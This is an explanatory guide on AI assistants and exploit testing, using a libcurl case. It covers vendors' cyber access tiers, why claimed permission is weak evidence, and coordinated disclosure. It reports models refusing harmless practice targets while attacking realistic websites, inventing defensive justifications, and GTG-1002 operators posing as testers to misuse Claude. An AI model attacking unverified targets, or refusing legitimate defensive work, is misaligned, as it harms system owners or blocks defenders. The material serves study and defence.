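| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction | Searching libcurl's source code for the flaw |
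| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, bug bounties, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Block | Turning the bad write into a takeover |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, debugging malware | Block | Repairing a password stealer hidden in the script |

The user's request is hard to classify. Running a supplied exploit unchanged on a local target resembles debugging and vulnerability identification, but it also resembles exploitation and bug bounty work, both of which Anthropic lists as high-risk. Anthropic accepts that the high-risk category includes security professionals' daily work, and that only context separates that work from an attacker's. It expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to people it knows are legitimate.

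A request such as "Fix the error in this script" could belong to any of three categories, depending on what the script does. Debugging ordinary code is benign, debugging an exploit is a form of exploit development, and debugging malware is prohibited.

Anthropic also blocks some harmless requests on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these blocked harmless requests the "safety margin", which results from requiring a request to look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A libcurl test may therefore fail to run on Fable 5 even when the user has done nothing wrong.

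Anthropic considers, among other criteria, how much the model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but wants it to find and fix those that other models can find. This is hard to apply to an unknown flaw, because nobody can be sure in advance which other models would find it. Checking the libcurl claim should raise less concern than an open-ended search, since the user has already said where the flaw is.

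### Anthropic's access tiers

People whose work the classifiers block can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Vulnerability triage and validation, malware analysis, incident response | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, with up to 75 approved users |
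| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 approved users |

The libcurl user needs only the lowest tier, which covers independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure (reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public). An individual with a paid plan can apply by showing a government photo ID, possibly taking a live selfie, and describing their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

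The higher tiers require evidence of professional work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show, for instance, a recent CVE credit or a recognized accreditation. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Every tier prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and "any request with stated malicious intent".

The program lists recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but no Fable model. The four categories written for Fable 5 are therefore only a rough guide to what each tier permits. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

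Many people use Claude through another company's product. That company can't pass its approval on to customers who write their own prompts, but on some platforms customers can link their own approval.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot program in February, alongside a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that its filters sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model and sometimes caught legitimate work by mistake. OpenAI then hoped that very few users would need to join the program. The program has since expanded and is now called Daybreak, with two tiers above standard access.

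Daybreak members must accept a Cyber Abuse Policy in addition to OpenAI's general usage policies, which last changed on 20 November 2026. OpenAI says the Cyber Abuse Policy bans using its services to compromise a computer system, and also bans dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. A test on the user's own copy of libcurl breaks none of these terms.

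Standard access is meant for secure code review, patching and general defensive work. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for tasks such as vulnerability triage, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds authorized penetration testing and "exploit validation or development", with access to models trained for security work. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to sign in.

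The libcurl test could fall under Blue if the user calls it vulnerability triage, or under Red, which an individual can't apply for, if they call it exploit validation. Anthropic puts "vulnerability triage and validation" together in its lowest tier, so the same person may find the test easier to arrange there. At either company, it makes sense to ask only whether libcurl makes the bad write, because that is the defensive part of the job.

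As of late November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Sol and the more capable Astra keep their standard safeguards. Approved users must also turn Daybreak on in Codex, where it is off by default.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures on how much difference the tiers make. OpenAI sent several models requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into one exploit, and counted how often each model complied.

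| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused nearly every request in this test. The large change came from training a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI ran the test itself and doesn't say how many requests it used. The figures measure how often the models complied, not whether their answers worked. They are also weak evidence of how the models would treat a libcurl user, whose request is much milder.

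One of OpenAI's examples asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. The request didn't name an owner or claim permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed, and the three other setups refused. A defender or a thief could have written the request, since ChocoPoC, the malware that attackers hid in fake exploits, also stole browser cookies. OpenAI relies instead on having checked who holds the account.

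### Why a statement of permission is weak evidence

Most users haven't gone through any such check. They write "I'm authorized to test this" or "this is my company's server". A liar can easily write the same thing, or invent a convincing job title or ticket number, and the assistant can't phone the company to check.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in a cyber espionage campaign. The group's operators posed as security testers, which was a plausible story because real testers ask for much of the same help.

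This calculation, which uses made-up rates, shows how little an assistant can learn from a user's claim of permission. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to help attack a live system, and 900 of them have the owner's permission. If 90% of the authorized people and 80% of the others claim permission, the assistant hears the claim from 810 authorized people and 80 unauthorized ones. Someone who makes the claim therefore has a 91% chance of being authorized, compared with 90% before they made it.

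If attackers learn that the sentence works, all 100 will write it, and the probability will fall to 89%. The claim will then count very slightly against the person making it.

Now suppose the developer checks identities, and 80% of the authorized people and 10% of the others pass. Of the 730 who pass, 720 (98.6%) are authorized. That is an improvement, but the check also shuts out 180 authorized people.

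A statement against the user's own interest deserves more weight, because few people who have permission would claim not to have it. If a user says the server belongs to a former employer who doesn't know about the test, the assistant should believe them and decline.

A document the user supplies, such as a signed letter from the system's owner, is weak evidence of authorization because the assistant usually can't tell a real one from one that a model wrote. A bug bounty program's published scope is better evidence, because the assistant can read it on the company's own website and the user didn't write it. The scope usually applies to anyone who follows the rules, so the user's identity hardly matters. The assistant still has to check that the scope covers the exact system and method.

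### How models respond to claimed permission

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) measured what models do when they can't verify permission. The researchers gave eight models from US companies 29 tasks involving website flaws. All the tasks were associated with government, healthcare, power or transport, where the researchers think an AI agent should never help attack a real system. Each model worked inside OpenAI's Codex and tried each task five times.

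Twenty of the tasks had an easy version, which used bare practice pages, and a realistic one. In one setup, the researchers displayed the practice pages under the addresses of real websites to see whether a model would look at the page before refusing. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. The researchers attributed Gemini's lower rate to a general willingness to help with attacks, not to better judgment about the target.

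In the realistic version, the researchers passed real websites through a relay and inserted vulnerable pages of their own. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, which had turned down every harmless practice page, never refused. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.1 Codex in 21. Most of those refusals came before the model had looked at the site. The researchers wanted the models to examine the target and then refuse, which happened in only 18 of the 800 runs.

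The models rarely refused even when they recognized that a website was real. The remaining tasks used unmodified live websites and asked only for reconnaissance and a plan, with no attack. After fetching the first page, most models usually identified the site as real (from 44% for the weakest model to 98% for the best). Seven of the eight still refused less than 5% of these tasks, and GPT-5.2 refused 13%.

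Jones and colleagues then asked the models why they had gone ahead. Permission described in the request was among the most common reasons. In the tasks that asked for a plan, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that was not in the request. Opus 4.5 sometimes apologized afterwards and asked for proof of authorization, which the researchers point out a user could easily forge. A model's later explanation may not reflect what caused its decision, so these answers are weaker evidence than the refusal counts.

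The study covers only web flaws, and most of its models are no longer the newest. It also ran every model inside Codex, so Claude and Gemini may behave differently in their own companies' products. Still, in both main results, models relied on the user's text when they could have checked the target. They refused a safe target because of its address and attacked a realistic one because of the accompanying story.

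### When safeguards block defenders

Stricter filters would stop more of these attacks but also more defenders. In July 2026, filters hindered people at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were responding to an attack on its systems. They turned to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

Incident responders have to examine the attacker's commands and code, so their requests can contain the same text as the attacker's. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, and OpenAI includes it in Daybreak Blue. But a program for approved users works only for people who joined before they needed it, because a two-day review is very slow for someone with an intruder in their network.

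Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across different companies' leading models. Approved users can still be refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber was already restricted to vetted users, yet it completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's test requests, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals.

An attacker can download an open-weight model as easily as Hugging Face's staff did, which weakens the case for strict filters but doesn't remove it. If the filtered models are considerably better at attacks than the open ones, the filters still withhold useful capability from attackers. How much they withhold probably changes with each new open release.

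### Judging the person or the action

Verified identity is much better evidence than a claim made in a chat. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks individuals' government IDs and other signals, such as the health of their device. It also requires a physical key, which makes an approved account harder to steal. A verified user also has more to lose by lying, since the company knows whom to ban or report.

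These checks can fail too. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process. OpenAI's Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, states that the program isn't expected to prevent all misuse.

An identity check shows who someone is, but the assistant needs to know whether the system's owner has permitted the test. Even Anthropic's Red Team Access partly relies on the applicant's word for this. It asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation is more credible than an anonymous one because it comes from a named organization, but nobody checks every target.

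The other approach is to judge the action. Jones and colleagues divide targets into three groups. An assistant would always refuse to attack critical infrastructure and always help with practice targets, such as capture-the-flag servers and dummy programs on the user's own machine. For all other targets, the decision would depend on context. They admit that most security work currently falls in this last group, so their scheme doesn't settle the hardest decisions.

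It does settle the libcurl case if the target really is local. The address alone doesn't prove this, as the practice pages behind real web addresses showed. In a sandbox, the assistant can check. If it built the target itself and has confirmed that the network is closed, the script can't attack anyone else's system.

That makes the user's claim of permission unnecessary, because authorization comes from a system's owner and here the tester controls every system involved. The table separates the question of authorization from the others the assistant has to answer.

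| Request | Whose permission it needs | What else the assistant should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the supplied script | Nobody's | Whether the explanation would repair the attack |
| Run the libcurl script unchanged in a closed sandbox | Nobody's | Isolation and the developer's rules |
| Factor an RSA key made for the test | Nobody's | Whether the primes could leak |
| Write a patch and a regression test for libcurl | Nobody's | Whether the patch works |
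| Test a closed-source program on the user's machine | Possibly the software company's, under the license | Isolation |
| Repair an exploit for an unpatched libcurl flaw | Nobody's while it stays in the sandbox | How much the result would help an attacker |
| Run the script against a company's website | The owner's, within a stated scope | The law and the site's other users |

The row about repairing an exploit shows the limits of authorization. A user who can prove they own a server that uses libcurl can permit an attack on that server, but the finished exploit would also work against everyone else who runs libcurl. So even when authorization is genuine, the assistant can't rely on it alone to decide how far to repair an attack on widely used software.

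The assistant doesn't need to question the libcurl user about their employer or ask for a letter. If the user then says they have permission to try the script on a real server, the assistant can decline that part without calling them a liar:

> I can't confirm that you're allowed to test that server, so I won't run the script against it. I can test the same libcurl release in this sandbox, and we don't need anyone's permission for that.

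The local test gives an honest user better evidence about libcurl anyway, so they lose little, and a dishonest user learns at most whether the script they already had causes a bad write.

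## Reporting the result and handling a real vulnerability

The assistant's answer should state the version and settings, the success signal, the result of the control run, and what would change the verdict. The user may paste the answer into a message to libcurl's maintainers, who could do little with just "confirmed" or "not confirmed". In the examples below, X.Y.Z stands for the release the user named.

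### Wording for each result

If the assistant didn't run the script, the user's claim is as likely to be true as it was before. The assistant should explain why it didn't run the script, because the user may be able to fix the problem.

> I haven't run your script, so the claim is untested. The script installs a package with a compiled file that I can't read, and I can't confirm that this sandbox blocks outgoing traffic. I planned to build libcurl X.Y.Z with default options on 64-bit Linux and look for a bad write in the memory checker's log, with an ordinary reply as the control. If you send me the package's source code and we use a sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic, I can run the test.

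If the script ran but nothing happened, "I couldn't reproduce it" isn't enough, because the user can't tell whether libcurl withstood the attack or never received it.

> Your script didn't make libcurl write past the end of its memory. I ran it unchanged five times against libcurl X.Y.Z, built with default options on 64-bit Linux. libcurl read the whole reply, and the function you named rejected the length. The memory checker reported nothing, although it caught a bad write I made on purpose. An ordinary reply of the same size caused no bad write either. This is good evidence against your claim for this build. If you still see the crash, I can test a matching build once I have the output of `curl --version`.

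If the reply had never reached that function, the assistant should call the claim untested, to avoid a false refutation.

A result from a minimal model needs the most careful wording, because a user can easily mistake it for a result about the software. This reply is about the closed-source program whose length calculation may wrap around.

> Your arithmetic is right, but I haven't tested the program. I had no copy of any version, so I wrote a ten-line model of the calculation. With 32-bit numbers, 4,294,967,290 plus 8 gave 2, which is the wraparound you predicted. As a control, I tried 64-bit numbers, and the sum didn't wrap. The real program may reject such a large length before adding anything. Testing the program or reading its source code could show whether it does.

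If the exploit worked on the real software in a local copy, the assistant can say so directly.

> Your script made libcurl X.Y.Z write past the end of a block of memory in all five runs. I built that release from the curl project's source with default options on 64-bit Linux and ran your script unchanged. The memory checker reported the bad write in the function you named. An ordinary server reply of the same size didn't cause a bad write, and your script no longer caused one when I added a length check to a copy of the code. I haven't tested whether a server could take over the program. If the maintainers find that a server can't send a reply like your script's in normal use, they may call this a bug rather than a vulnerability.

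This reply doesn't call the flaw a vulnerability, because the maintainers decide that.

### When the user is convinced

A user who has spent weeks on a finding may take any encouragement as confirmation that the exploit works, so the assistant should state the result in its first sentence and leave out phrases such as "very promising". If it wrote down before the test what result would disprove the claim, it can refer to that.

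Overstating the failure is also a mistake. "libcurl is secure" goes far beyond a test of one reply on one build. A fair answer might be:

> The test went against your claim. libcurl read the whole reply and the checker found no bad write, which we agreed beforehand would mean the claim was false. I know you've put a lot of work into this, but I wouldn't report it on this evidence. The result doesn't rule out other flaws in libcurl. Here are the commands I used, so you can repeat the test.

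The assistant should test again if the user replies with a new fact, such as a different build option, but it should keep its answer the same if they only repeat that they are sure.

The user can still send the report, and the assistant can help them include the failed test so that the maintainers know about it when they assess the claim.

### Whether the flaw is new

A successful run shows that the flaw is real, but not that the user found it first. An assistant with web access can look in several places:

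- The published CVE records for libcurl and the curl project's security advisories, searching for the function's name and the type of flaw.
- The project's fixed issues and release notes, because a security fix sometimes appears there as an ordinary bug fix.
- The newest source code, to see whether the function now checks the length.

Reading the newest code is the most reliable of these checks because it doesn't depend on how anyone described the fix. A search of CVE records alone can easily miss a fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings from its models to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Some of those maintainers had shipped the fix without publishing an advisory.

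A public search won't find a report that someone else has sent privately. In April 2026, the researcher Himanshu Anand reported that an online store let anyone complete a purchase for zero dollars. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but it doesn't give the total number of reports, so the share that are duplicates may have grown less.

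The assistant should therefore write "I found no earlier report" and list where it looked, rather than write "this is new". If it finds a CVE for the same flaw, it can give the user its number and the release that fixed the flaw. The user then doesn't need to report the flaw, though finding it is still a good result for a student.

### Stopping once the exploit works

The assistant should stop once the memory checker has reported the bad write and the control run is clean. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives other government agencies standard wording for their rules on outside testing. Under it, researchers must stop as soon as they establish that a flaw exists or come across sensitive data. The .gov domain registry's *Vulnerability disclosure policy* also bans using an exploit to take data, keep access or move to other systems.

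Those rules protect live systems. A sandbox holds no strangers' data, but going further there would still produce a more useful attack, so the assistant doesn't attempt a takeover, explore what the exploit gives access to, or test it on other versions. The maintainers will want to know which releases have the flaw, and the assistant can usually tell from when the faulty line first appeared in the project's history. If the history is unclear, the maintainers can ask for another run with the same reply.

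The user already has the script, so the assistant only needs to return the evidence. This includes the checker's report, the build commands, the control result, and any patch or regression test it wrote. It shouldn't return a tidier or more reliable exploit.

### A short report for the maintainers

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written jointly by US, Japanese, Dutch and UK agencies, describes an ideal report as a minimized proof of concept, a write-up and an impact assessment. According to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company's reports on flaws in other people's software typically also include the affected versions and, where feasible, a ready-made environment for reproducing the problem.

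Length doesn't help. Google found that the average report it receives is three times as long as before, partly because AI agents now write reports. The libcurl report could be this short:

> A malicious server can make libcurl X.Y.Z write past the end of a block of memory when a program fetches a page from it. The program needs no unusual options. I reproduced this five times on 64-bit Linux with a default build. I've attached the script, the memory checker's report, the build commands and a regression test. An ordinary reply of the same size causes no bad write. I haven't shown that the server can take control of the program. I found no earlier report in your advisories, fixed issues or current code. An AI assistant ran the first test and drafted this report, and I repeated the test.

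The user should include the last sentence only if it is true. Anthropic labels its AI-discovered findings as such, and a security engineer at OpenAI reviews every finding from an automated system before it is sent. A user who can't explain the report will also struggle to answer the maintainers' questions.

### How disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report. The user can find the right channel in the project's security policy or its `security.txt` file. curl now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public, but a user who isn't sure how severe a flaw is should report it privately and let the maintainers decide.

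The maintainers then acknowledge the report, which CISA and its partners suggest doing within two or three business days. If they agree that the flaw is real, they write a fix and ideally let the user check it. They also arrange a CVE number, which many software makers can issue for their own products. Finally, they publish the fix and an advisory, usually crediting the user.

If the maintainers never answer, the user can turn to CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that contacts software makers on a reporter's behalf. CERT/CC typically responds within 48 hours, but it gives low priority to reports with neither a PoC nor a proposed patch and may decline them. It also declines some good reports because it lacks the staff.

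Disclosure policies set deadlines so that a software maker can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced those deadlines in November with a single one that will shrink over time. Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days later.

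| Organization | When it normally publishes | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days after the report, fixed or not; 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Flaws that attackers already exploit or that are already public |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days if attackers already exploit the flaw |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or once a patch is out | 14 more days if a fix is under way; 7 days if attackers already exploit the flaw |
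| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Sooner for active attacks, later for hard changes such as those to a standard |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline, usually with the vendor's consent | May publish without consent, for example if the vendor doesn't respond |

These terms come from the organizations' own policies, including CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic's new policy doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS-Scanner.

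Anthropic and Project Zero give the same main reason for the change. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it once did. Marcus Hutchins objected in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will "burn out and give up". His objection has some weight, since only about 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported by early November had a known patch, although many of those reports were recent. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left deadlines open, partly because more complex bugs may take longer to fix. Duplicate discoveries have grown since then, which makes an open-ended wait harder to defend for a serious flaw.

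The policies also differ on what to do after a fix comes out. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so people can install the update. Silvanovich argues that such a delay no longer helps, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. She is probably right about well-equipped attackers, but a delay may still slow those who need the published details.

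None of these deadlines binds the libcurl user. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies cover flaws the companies discover themselves, so someone who finds a flaw while using Claude or ChatGPT has to report it themselves. The simplest course is to follow the project's policy or, if it has none, to propose a date in the first message. For an individual, 45 to 90 days seems a reasonable opening proposal.

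Until the details are published, the user should keep them out of other chatbots. In a message on Openwall's website (2026), a maintainer warned that operators may train their models on what people paste in, which could help others find the same flaw. The risk depends on the service and its settings, so the user should also check the settings of the assistant they have already told.

### Apple's cap on reports

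Bad reports can delay even a well-tested one. In 2026 Apple responded to a surge of AI-generated reports by limiting how many each researcher could have open at once. Researchers who reached the limit had to wait 30 days before filing again, though they could ask for a higher quota.

Bynario, a seven-person Italian security startup, had reported eight exploits to Apple the year before, but with ChatGPT's help it found more than 50 in three weeks. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, relays the Financial Times' account that the limit initially blocked Bynario from reporting five of them. One of the five, now CVE-2026-43760, was in the Mac's screen-sharing feature. It let someone who could already log in to share the screen read protected files and then take full control of the machine.

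Bynario's chief executive estimated that the exploit was worth $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Headlines used the top figure. Apple has since contacted the company. Neither account gives the length of the delay or any sign that attackers used the flaw in the meantime.

Apple's cap counts reports regardless of quality, so it also limits a team that suddenly has many real findings. A false report can take a slot that could have gone to a real one. An assistant that tests a claim before the user reports it helps avoid this, and it can suggest reporting the most serious confirmed flaw first.

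### If the user plans to publish or use the exploit

Some users will want to publish at once, for credit or because they distrust the vendor. CERT/CC tells reporters that they own the information and may disclose it whenever they like. But early publication can reveal the flaw to attackers before there is a fix, and CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* warns that it can have legal consequences for the reporter.

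The assistant can explain this and offer to help with a private report first. It shouldn't polish an exploit for immediate release. If the user is worried about credit, they can borrow a method from Anthropic, which publishes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a text) of each finding before revealing the details. The user adds a long random string to the report, so that nobody can test guesses against the hash, and publishes only the hash. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash and see that the user had the same text earlier.

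If the vendor hasn't responded by the deadline, publishing may be the best way to protect people. CERT/CC recommends giving users enough information to understand the problem and defend themselves, but not a full proof-of-concept exploit that others could misuse. The assistant can help write an advisory like this.

A user who says they will attack someone with the exploit, or sell it on the black market, is different. The assistant should stop helping with it, including by explaining failures or supplying logs. It shouldn't pretend that the test failed, either. It can simply say:

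> You've told me you plan to use this on a company's server, so I won't help with the exploit any further. I can still help you report the flaw to libcurl's maintainers.

### If the test reached someone else's system

If the sandbox log shows that the libcurl script contacted a stranger's server, the assistant should stop the run at once and have the operator cut the sandbox's network connection from the host, since a hidden process may still be running. It shouldn't connect again to see what happened or to undo a change, because that would be another unauthorized access. In several of the 2026 evaluation incidents, the models did the most harm by continuing.

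The tester should keep the sandbox this time, although they normally delete it after a run. The logs should show the address, the times, every request and every response. If a response may contain someone's private data, the assistant shouldn't read further or repeat any of it in the chat. The operator should restrict access to the copy and ask the owner what to do with it.

The assistant should then tell the user what happened, even if the contact looks harmless:

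> The test contacted a server outside the sandbox. It sent 12 requests to the address in your script between 14:31 and 14:32 UTC, and one reply may contain account records. I've stopped the run and kept the logs. The server's owner needs to know, and I can help you write to them now.

If the script also sent out any of the user's files or passwords, the user should change those passwords from a different computer.

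Whoever ran the test should notify the owner promptly, through the security contact on the owner's website or through the hosting company if there isn't one. The notice should include the times, the address the requests came from, what the requests did, what data may have come back, and what the tester doesn't know. If the script got into the system, the tester may want a lawyer's advice, but the owner needs the facts quickly to close the hole and check for damage. If the test ran in a hosted sandbox, the tester should also tell the assistant's provider, because the same open connection could affect other tests.
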